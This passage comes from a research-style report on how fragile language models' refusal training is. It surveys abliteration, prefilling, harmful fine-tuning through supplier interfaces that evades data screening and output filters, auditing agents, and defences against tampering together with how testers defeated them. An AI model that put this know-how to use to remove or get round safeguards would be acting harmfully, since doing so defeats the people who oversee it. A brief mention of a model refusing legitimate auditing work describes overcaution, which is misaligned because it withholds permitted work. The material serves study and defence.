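Here p(w) is the probability that the safety-trained model assigns to the word w, q(w) is the probability that the base model assigns to it, and the sum runs over all possible next words. D is zero when the two models agree exactly. D was high for the first few words and much lower after them, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied enough of the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models went from giving harmful answers almost never to giving them over 50 percent of the time.

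Fine-tuning appears to exploit the same weakness. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, and six weight updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. The probabilities of the first few words of its answers changed most. The harmless examples that Guo and colleagues built to separate stock phrases from refusals are also consistent with this explanation.

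Qi and colleagues blame the way developers train refusals. People write example refusals that refuse from the start, rather than ones that begin with dangerous instructions and then break off. When developers reward or penalise a model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised. If this explanation is right, training that reaches further into the answer should hold better, and there is some evidence that it does. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made it more resistant to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training material and made harmful words less likely throughout the answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the effect was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training. This helped against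 attacks that supply the opening words, but it is weaker evidence about a state that has the weights, because the state can retrain the later words as well.

A model with shallow safety training can still have information about harm later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signals separate harmful from harmless text more and more clearly as an answer goes on, although mainly at the special markers that open the model's turn. This agrees with the result from Zhao and colleagues. Standard training does little to connect these signals to a refusal once the answer has begun.

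### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that about 3 percent of the weights in two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, mattered for refusal and little for anything else. Deleting these weights raised the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from zero to over 90 percent. The smaller model's average score on six ordinary tests fell from 58 percent but stayed above 50 percent. Many other weights matter for both refusal and ordinary tasks. When the researchers deleted the weights most important to safety without keeping those that ordinary tasks need, the score fell to about 35 percent.

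If refusal depended only on that 3 percent of the weights, freezing them should protect it. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights most important to safety while fine-tuning the smaller model on ordinary, harmless examples. After 100 examples, the model failed to refuse 94 percent of harmful requests with no weights frozen, and 89 percent with 67 percent of its weights frozen. Freezing helped only when there were very few examples. With 10, it cut the failure rate from 53 to 23 percent. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

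These figures count any answer without a recognisable refusal as a success for the attacker, so they overstate how much useful help the model gave. Wei and colleagues also tested only Llama 2, because few openly available models had such extensive safety training. The result is still a reason not to verify a model by comparing only its safety-critical weights with a certified copy, since those weights could be unchanged in a model that no longer refuses.

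### Drift back towards the original training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, look for the cause in the amount of training data, which is far larger for pre-training than for safety training. They argue that when further training disturbs the model, it moves away from each dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

size of the dataset × movement away from it ≈ the same for every dataset

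Ji and colleagues predict that if the pre-training data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a disturbance would move the model about 10,000 times further from its safety training than from its pre-training. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. They derive the rule by treating the model as a program that compresses its training data. They name their assumption about how that data is distributed as the derivation's main theoretical weakness.

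Their experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size. In one, they saved three successive versions of a model during training, then compared training it forwards to a later version with training it back to an earlier one. Training back gave a lower training error in every comparison, across three Llama models and three datasets, but the difference was sometimes very small (0.2320 against 0.2327 in one case). In another, they trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples behaved better at first but lost their safety faster. The initial fall was also steeper in models with more pre-training and in larger models, though the largest had only 7 billion weights.

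Qi and colleagues expect deeper safety training to last longer, which seems to conflict with Ji and colleagues' finding that models with more safety training revert faster. But Qi and colleagues use depth to mean how far into an answer the training reaches, while Ji and colleagues use it to mean how far the training has moved the model from its original state. Both could be right if extra examples of the usual kind made a model safer without making its safety last longer. TamperBench does not settle the matter, since post-training made Qwen models somewhat more resistant but not Llama models. A direct test would take one model, separately vary the amount of safety training and how far into an answer it reaches, and then fine-tune every version in the same way.

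The accounts disagree more seriously about how to fix the problem. If refusal is fragile because it is concentrated in one direction or a few percent of the weights, developers could try to spread it more widely. Ji and colleagues' reasoning implies that this would not help much while the safety data remained tiny compared with the pre-training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends that reasoning to individual training examples, which could help explain why some routine updates weaken refusal more than others. Both accounts give developers reason to try including safety material in pre-training.

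### Safety material in early training

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether the effects of such material survive an activation edit. They used versions of SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion weights, that differed in how the developers had handled dangerous content in the pre-training data. Some versions had learned only from text that passed a safety filter. For others, the developers had also rewritten unsafe passages as educational or cautionary text, labelled harmful content, or added dialogues containing refusals. The researchers gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after abliteration.

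The version that combined all these measures kept most of its refusals. The version trained on filtered and rewritten text refused the largest number of harmful requests before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterwards. An inspector who ranked the unedited models by how often they refused would therefore have put an easily altered model first. Adding labels or refusal dialogues to the rewritten text reduced the loss, which suggests that combining several kinds of safety material spreads the refusal signal more widely within the model than using one kind.

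Among well-known models in the same study, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals and GLM-4 also lost some, but Qwen3 lost none. This doesn't make Qwen3 tamper-resistant, since Hossain and colleagues removed most of the restraint from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by fine-tuning it on 64 examples. Agnihotri and colleagues also applied only one form of edit with the same settings throughout, whereas a more persistent operator would adjust the settings after a failure. The SmolLM2 result is limited too, because it comes from one very small model and doesn't cover fine-tuning.

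When asked to judge whether answers were refusals, SmolLM2 and GLM-4 each classified nearly all of their own model family's answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that a more reliable judge marked as compliance. An inspector would therefore need an independent judge to count refusals.

If safety pre-training worked in a large model, a state that has kept its base model could no longer remove the restraint in the easiest way, by repeating the post-training without it. The base model would have the restraint too, and replacing that model would mean paying for pre-training again. But a military model has to learn about weapons and campaigns, so its developers could not simply filter that material out. They would have to teach the subject and the restraint together, which is harder than what the SmolLM2 experiments attempted.

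### Putting refusal back

Two papers from 2026 instead try to strengthen refusal using the refusal direction. Both start from models that other people have fine-tuned for ordinary work, and edit the weights without retraining.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, took the refusal direction from the original safety-trained model and wrote it into the fine-tuned one. They designed the edit to act strongly on harmful requests and hardly at all on harmless ones, and tested it on five medical, legal and financial models with 7 or 9 billion weights. The clearest success was a financial version of Gemma 2, which had complied with 21 percent of ordinary harmful requests and 72 percent of harmful requests about finance. After the edit, it complied with 0 and 7 percent. Across the five models, the edit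 raised refusals of harmless requests by an average of 0.2 percentage points, while adding the direction to the activations raised them by 94 points.

The other results are weaker examples of restored refusal. The three Llama 2 models had never stopped refusing ordinary harmful requests, so the edit could only improve their resistance to jailbreaks and to harmful questions in their own fields. The gains were uneven, and the edit made no difference to the financial version on two of the jailbreak tests.

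Chhabra and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning had changed the medical version of Llama 2 internally. At the layer they studied, the refusal signal had lost about a quarter of its strength, almost all of it because of changes in earlier layers rather than in the layer's own weights. The harmless medical training had weakened the signal but left the mechanism for refusal largely intact, which helps to explain why a small edit can restore refusal.

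Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, make one patch for each family of models, a small file of added weights that an operator can attach to or detach from any fine-tuned version. For models with 1 to 2 billion weights, finding the safety direction took one to two minutes on one GPU. On eight altered versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, the patch raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, above the original model's 55.8. On an average of four scores, which also cover computer misuse, unnecessary refusals and general ability, the patch regained 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost in fine-tuning. In a family of models with 27 billion weights, the patch raised the safety score by 5.6 points but lowered the score for accepting harmless requests by 7.6. The three AI judges all agreed on only 22 percent of the answers they scored, and Han and Takahashi treat the sizes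 of these changes as rough.

Restoring refusal is therefore about as easy as removing it, at least when harmless training has weakened it. There is less evidence about deliberate removal, which Chhabra and colleagues did not test. Han and Takahashi included a few models whose refusals had been removed on purpose, and in their larger models the patch often had less effect on these uncensored versions. One of their small models, which its publisher had abliterated, scored only 1.9 points below the original on safety, so there was little to repair.

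A state that kept the certified weights could restore the original model without a patch. After a year of updates, it might want a patch so that it had a refusing version of the current model ready when the inspector returned. Han and Takahashi warn that someone could also reverse the same file to weaken refusal.

Han and Takahashi compared the refusal direction in each fine-tuned model with the one in its original. How closely the two matched was a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour had deteriorated. In the small Llama family, the match ranged from almost perfect to a cosine similarity of 0.18, which is close to a right angle. Some models with a nearly perfect match had deteriorated badly, so an inspector who examined only the refusal direction, without testing thousands of answers, could miss such changes.

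## Fine-tuning experiments through company interfaces

Abliteration and the patches that restore refusal both require access to the weights. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the company keeps the weights and can screen the customer's examples, test the altered model before anyone uses it, and withdraw it later. Safety training should therefore last longer in these models than in downloaded ones.

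### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, through the company's public interface. According to a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, were enough to compromise the model's safeguards. The model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including for malware and hate speech. Stanford HAI concludes that fine-tuning interfaces bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Also in 2023, Zhan and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove refusals from GPT-4, a stronger model.

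OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the fine-tuned versions of both models. A supplier can shut down every altered copy of a model it hosts on a single day, but a version of Llama 2 altered in 2023 will still run for anyone who kept the file.

### Later models with screening

By 2025 the suppliers had stronger models and had added checks on training data. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) tested the strongest models that three companies then let customers fine-tune: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers also fine-tuned an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost all harmful requests, and the highest harmfulness score on the StrongREJECT benchmark was 6 percent, for Gemini. Afterwards every model scored above 80 percent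 and refused very little. The researchers got harmful examples past the screening at OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google did not block such examples before training.

These scores are close to the worst-case ones that TamperBench found for ordinary open-weight models. The studies used different attacks, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the companies' control of the weights seems to have made little difference. The models also did not consistently refuse questions on any one subject. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the DeepSeek model answered every question at least seven times, and Murphy and colleagues report that the other models behaved similarly.

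As in TamperBench, a model could score high and still be damaged. One altered DeepSeek model scored over 93 percent, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. They therefore reported a lower-scoring version that still gave detailed answers. A military that altered its own planner would also have to read the model's answers to check for this kind of damage.

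Murphy and colleagues partly blame the developers, who they say barely seemed to be trying. They write that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks in the experiment. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what a determined developer could achieve. But the researchers add that nobody knows how to guarantee that a fine-tunable model is safe against more sophisticated attacks.

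*No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuning attack that changes more of the model's answer than earlier attacks did. Those mostly changed the first few words, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect, so a supplier can block them by having the original, safety-trained model write the opening. The new attack gets around this defence and produces harmful answers that output filters miss. It succeeded 57 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 72 percent against Claude Haiku. These rates are lower than the scores in *Illusory Safety*, but the two studies measured different things and this attack was built to defeat more defences. OpenAI paid the researchers a bounty of 2,000 dollars for reporting the problem, and Anthropic acknowledged it as a vulnerability.

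### The limit of screening one example at a time

A supplier might respond to each new attack with a better filter. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that this cannot work as long as the filter judges each example separately.

A filter of this kind checks whether an example breaks the rules or looks unusual, so it can catch a recipe for a bomb or gibberish that might be a code. But if every example in a dataset is an exchange the supplier permits, with an answer the model might well have given anyway, the filter has no basis for rejecting any of them, whatever the dataset teaches as a whole. A stricter filter would also reject ordinary training data, because that data contains the same exchanges.

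The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that suppliers allow harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to translate a threat or to classify a message as malicious. The second is that a model's answers to similar questions vary naturally, so a filter has to tolerate the variation. Both are realistic. A supplier could make the first assumption false by banning all harmful text from requests, but it would lose customers such as those who moderate online forums. Davies and colleagues also extend the attack to cases where the training data contains no harmful text.

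The researchers tried the attack on OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, using multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives and copyright theft. The fine-tuned models answered harmful questions, and the attack evaded both OpenAI's own checks and a stricter monitor the researchers had built, which caught other researchers' attacks. This shows that the gap exists, but it is weaker evidence that much harm can pass through it, since a choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information and a plan for an invasion runs to many pages.

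An inspector who read a state's training data one example at a time would face the same limit. They would have to consider the examples together and then examine what the model had learned from them.

### Auditing the whole job

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could detect harmful fine-tuning. The agent received the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and decided how long to investigate before assigning a risk score from 0 to 10. The test set had eight models fine-tuned with known attacks and five fine-tuned harmlessly. Each harmful dataset had passed content screening. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools.

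The detection rate depends on how many false alarms the supplier will accept. The table shows how often the agent raised the alarm when auditing harmful models, with false alarms in 1 percent of audits of harmless models.

| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions of its own to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard list of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
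| Data, questions, and the standard list adapted to what it found in the data | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus a summary of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The standard list did badly because several of the altered models gave harmful answers only to requests in a particular form, which the agent could work out from the training data. This is the study's most important result for arms control, because an inspector with a list of test requests but no training data would be working under the conditions in the second row. A state could keep a model that passes every test on the list but responds differently to its own officers.

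The 56.2 percent detection rate depends heavily on allowing a single false alarm, since each set of tools was tested in 100 audits of harmless models and a 1 percent false-alarm rate means one audit. If the supplier tolerated no false alarms, detection fell to 6.2 percent with the full set of tools, compared with 45.3 percent for the simpler set in the fourth row. Some of the false alarms were partly justified, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety and the agent noticed when it had.

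Even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would be a problem for a large supplier. If customers submitted 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of those and raise about 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 19 would be real. An inspector has far fewer models to examine, but a false accusation between governments is more serious than annoying a customer. Accepting more false alarms would not help much, since the full set of tools still detected only 60.1 percent of malicious jobs at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

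The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Egler and colleagues chose it over the more capable Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to engage with some of the material. Today's models are much stronger, and an auditor built on one of them would probably do better.

### Suppliers' checks and powers

Some suppliers test the fine-tuned model as well as screening the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which both Microsoft and OpenAI sell. The first looks for harmful content in the training examples and stops the job if it finds too much. The second holds simulated conversations with the finished model and blocks its deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds. The checks cover violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness,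 and self-harm, which makes them poorly suited to military use. Legitimate training data for a military planner is full of violence, while a calm discussion of how to seize a port might not count as violent.

OpenAI also monitors how customers use its models. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. The company can also block a single user, currently for suspicious biological or chemical activity. Google added a similar feature on 11 November 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe anonymous labels that let Google trace a violation to one end user, so it doesn't have to act against everyone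 who shares an account.

Checks like these sometimes give inconsistent results. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer whose training data was about planning steps for data analysis complained that a model had failed the company's safety test, although another trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. An inspector's test that gave different verdicts on the same model could not settle a dispute between states.

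### What customers can still fine-tune

The models in these experiments are old, and suppliers have since narrowed what customers can alter. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. It gave no reason in its notice. Tessl, a software company, links the closure to newer models needing less fine-tuning, so it would be wrong to present it as a safety measure. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* listed only three models, all from the GPT-4.1 family, and one was due to shut down in October.

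AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Amazon stopped new fine-tuning of that model in March 2026 and retired the model that September in the region that had offered fine-tuning.

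Google, by contrast, made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on Google Cloud on 20 November 2026, though its announcements of the newer Gemini 4 models that month don't mention fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists GPT-5 as available by invitation only. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's blog, davevoutila (2026) writes that the company is extending fine-tuning of GPT-4o for current customers, so new customers apparently cannot start.

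| Seller | Models | Who can start a new job in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | recently active customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft (announcement of February 2026) | GPT-4o | customers already using it |
| Microsoft (documentation from mid-2026) | GPT-4.1, o4-mini | customers generally |
| Microsoft (documentation from mid-2026) | GPT-5 | invited customers |
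| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | customers generally |
| Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | nobody |

Ordinary customers therefore apparently cannot fine-tune GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Governments may get better terms in private contracts, as Microsoft's invitations suggest. Anyone can also download a strong model and alter it without asking a supplier.

### A supplier compared with an inspector

When a supplier suspects a customer, it can examine the training examples, the original model, the altered model and the customer's later requests, whereas an inspector has only what the state chooses to provide. The state could hand over sanitised training data, or present an already altered model as the original, and the inspector would have no independent record to check them against. Egler and colleagues' auditor missed more than two fifths of the harmful cases even though it could trust everything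 it was given.

Suppliers' records also have gaps. Microsoft keeps only the verdict of its safety checks on whether a model may be deployed, and customers can delete the training files they uploaded. A treaty that relied on a supplier's records would have to require the supplier to keep them.

The supplier's power to revoke access matters at least as much. A supplier that learns a customer has removed a model's refusals can switch the model off, even if screening failed months earlier. An inspector who learns the same about a model in a defence ministry's data centre can only report it. The other parties may protest or impose sanctions, but the model keeps running in the meantime.

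A state could rent its military AI from a foreign company, which would hold the weights and the logs. That would make a certificate much more durable, but it would let the company or its government turn off the state's planning system in a crisis, and few defence ministries would agree to that. A domestic supplier would not solve the inspector's problem, because the government under inspection could order the supplier to remove the restraint and keep quiet.

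A supplier can most reliably prevent harmful fine-tuning by not offering fine-tuning at all. A treaty could similarly require a state to freeze its certified model, but a frozen planning model would learn nothing about new radars or ships. Inspectors would still have to check the state's own computers continuously to make sure nobody was training a copy elsewhere.

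## Tests of safeguards built to survive modification

An inspector has none of a supplier's control over a model, so a certificate will last only if the restraint itself is hard to remove. Several groups have tried to build such tamper-resistant safeguards, mostly to make open-weight models safer to publish. Their realistic aim is to make removal require a lot of work, since they can't expect to make it impossible.

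### Training against simulated tampering

Ordinary safety training takes no account of what happens if someone changes the weights again. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, does take account of it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe the method. In each round of training, the developer runs a short harmful fine-tuning attack on the model and measures how harmful the attacked model has become. The developer then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights, the two kinds of training minimise different things:

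- ordinary safety training: harm(θ)
- TAR: the average of harm(attack(θ)) over a set of simulated attacks

Another part of the training keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to the original. The simulated attacks have to be short because the developer repeats them in every round, whereas a real attacker can train for thousands of steps, where a step is one update of the weights. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models, they used 750 rounds, with attacks of 4 to 16 steps.

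Some developers instead let the attack succeed but try to make it ruin the model. SEAM, by Wang and colleagues, is one of these self-degrading designs. Fine-tuning moves the weights in whichever direction most quickly reduces the error on the training examples. If g is that direction for harmful examples and u is the direction for ordinary useful ones, SEAM trains the model to lower

cos(g, u) = (g · u) / (|g| |u|)

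This is 1 when the two directions coincide and −1 when they are opposite. When it is near −1, each training step towards harmful answers also makes the model less competent. Such a design would suit arms control well if it worked, because a state that removed the restraint would also lose its planner.

### What outside testers found

These defences looked durable in their inventors' tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and a partly different group of colleagues retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise. According to a summary by Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), repeating the attack with a different random seed, training program, schedule, prompt template or dataset overturned the original conclusions. A random seed determines only chance details, such as the order of the examples, so an attacker who failed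 once might succeed just by trying again.

Later tests gave similar results. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite nine studies to support their conclusion that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing defences. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained published models whose developers had trained them to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured how many steps each model took to score 60 percent on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge. At the fastest training speed they tried, models with defences added after pre-training took about 20 to 70 steps, compared with 10 for an undefended model. At the slowest speed, the model defended with TAR still scored 31 percent after 510 steps, so testing only at that speed would have made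 the defence look strong.

Kuo and colleagues used abliteration instead of fine-tuning, and also tried supplying the opening words of a compliant answer. They reasoned that TAR and SEAM guard against an attacker who teaches the model something harmful, but a pre-trained model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and only its refusals keep the attacker from getting it. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on three standard lists that three versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after abliteration.

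| Version | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13 to 85 | 5 to 97 | 7 to 97 |
| With SEAM | 2 to 73 | 0 to 96 | 1 to 93 |
| With TAR | 5 to 26 | 4 to 62 | 29 to 33 |

The paper says the share of harmful requests that defended models answered rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, although TAR started at 29 percent on HarmBench. The higher figures favour the attacker because they count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, whereas an operator who wants one working model has to pick one variant. When a single variant was chosen in advance using other requests, the SEAM model answered 84 percent of AdvBench but only 8 percent of HarmBench. TAR held up better, but its figures are less certain because its HarmBench result is 33 percent in one table and 77 percent in another. TAR also damaged the model's abilities the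 most. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the ordinary model scored 68 percent, the SEAM version 63 and the TAR version 47.

Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the attacks that a model is trained to resist. In a separate comparison on the same Llama model, this cut abliteration's success rate from 99 to 65 percent but left fine-tuning's at about 77 percent. With TAR added, the rates were 67 percent for abliteration and 43 percent for fine-tuning. Such training seems to help mainly against the attacks a developer has thought to include.

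Zloczower and colleagues make a similar criticism of the whole field. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, for example one who makes only small changes to the weights or trains only briefly. The defender has to commit to a design before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. They applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then trained each defended model three times through a set of 9,000 harmful examples. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale of 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, at the highest training speed, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

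One defence, VAA, did hold on Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.07. But the protected model was weaker from the start, scoring 43 percent on a set of ability tests where ordinary Zephyr scored 66. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.24 and ability fell from 46 to 26 percent, which would leave an operator with a model of little use. Another defence, CTRAP, is meant to make a model collapse under harmful training, but on Zephyr harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while ability fell only from 57 to 50 percent.

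Each of these runs used a single random seed, and Zloczower and colleagues say they do not know whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack. TamperBench, which used different attacks, also found little benefit from most hardening methods. Based on these retests, an inspector has no reason to keep a certificate valid for longer because a developer has used one of these defences.

### Slowing later training

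Rosati and colleagues offer a general explanation of how such defences slow an attacker down. Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill, towards lower error, one step at a time. Where the slope bends sharply, a long step overshoots, so the attacker has to take short ones. Let L measure the sharpest bend, d the distance to weights that do the new task well, and ε the error the attacker will accept. Under idealised assumptions, the best method of this kind is guaranteed to arrive after about

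√(2Ld² / ε) − 1

steps. Multiplying L by 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by roughly 100. The distance d is usually short, because a pre-trained model is already close to being able to do the task, and earlier attempts to lengthen it failed. That leaves L.

Their own method, SpecDef, raises L without changing the model's answers. It makes a few of the model's matrices greatly stretch the signals passing through them, and adds layers that shrink the signals back. Scores on ordinary tests barely changed. When the stretch was large enough, every attempt at ordinary retraining wrecked the model, and three more sophisticated training methods did not avoid the problem.

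Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can undo it by spreading the stretch over extra layers. If k layers share a stretch of M, each needs only the kth root of M. A stretch of one billion shared among four layers comes to about 178 in each, and in a test with one protected layer, adding three layers was enough to make learning fast again. The larger model needs more computing resources, but only in proportion to the number of layers added. In a small model with nearly every layer protected, undoing the strongest version took about ten times as many weights, but the time for each training step rose only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The proof covers any defence that slows training in this way, under fairly standard assumptions about the network.

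The SpecDef paper's analysis excludes attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch, which a state with its own AI programme can do. According to the paper, even a substantial training cost would not stop state actors. SpecDef also blocks harmless training. This could prevent the accidental weakening of a restraint, but it would also give a military that had to teach its model about a new radar a legitimate reason to remove the protection.

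Researchers have continued to work on slowing the removal of safeguards. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model trained to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology scored 36 percent on WMDP-Bio after relearning from 60 examples, while the same model without the new protection scored 63 percent. That is a very small attack, and the continued-training results suggest withholding judgment until the protection is tested against a longer one.

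### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues got better results by intervening much earlier. They removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used another AI model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of those terms. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training text and 9 percent of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. The weak version filtered the main text in the same way, but used a second model to review the flagged documents in the final set and removed only about 5 percent of that set. Even with this review, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

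The models were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models did no better than chance on the related biology questions when the test did not show them the possible answers side by side. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. The fine-tuning ran for about 10,000 steps, which took some 17 hours on two GPUs. By their estimate, the filtered models withstood it more than ten times better than models with defences added after pre-training. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal signals when a dangerous subject comes up. A state could therefore keep updating a filtered model for ordinary reasons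 without restoring the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

Interfering directly with the filtered models' internal signals raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but not on those in the other format, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it mainly taught the models to guess better. Giving a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer was simpler and worked more clearly, because the model could read the abstract and answer correctly. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. This is a serious weakness for military purposes, because a planning system will normally work from documents that its operators supply.

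Rosati and colleagues later retested the strongly filtered model. They trained it on questions from the WMDP-Bio test itself instead of the scientific text that O'Brien and colleagues had used, and its score on held-out questions rose from 41 to 62 percent in about 126 steps. Part of that gain may be skill at taking the test, since O'Brien and colleagues had found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. But 62 percent is well above that, and the result suggests that the protection depends a good deal on the kind of data an attacker has.

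O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that 10,000 steps is much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good training data to be harder, and mention that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. That might stop a small group, but a defence ministry that wanted to restore knowledge of military operations would have its own archives to train on.

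Their models were not chat models and were weaker than others of their size, so the result may not carry over to a leading system. The researchers also tried a more aggressive measure, adding false biology documents to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success. During pre-training, they alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous subjects. At one billion weights, this model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained only on filtered text did. The trade-off between this protection and performance on other text improved with model size.

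### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has tried something similar on a far larger model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company removed cyberattack material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would advance the state of the art in hacking.

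*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the older Kimi K3 solved only 33.3 percent. The rest of the new model's training added far more hacking skill than the cuts removed, probably because exploiting a flaw draws on the same skills as finding and fixing one. The new model also builds on K3, so it may have kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

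These scores do not show whether someone with the weights could cheaply recover the lost ten points. Both reports appeared before the weights were due for release on 4 November, so they cannot show whether anyone has since tried. Moonshot has no need to try, because it already has the uncut version, which it trained for comparison. A state could also train both versions and show the inspector only the cut one.

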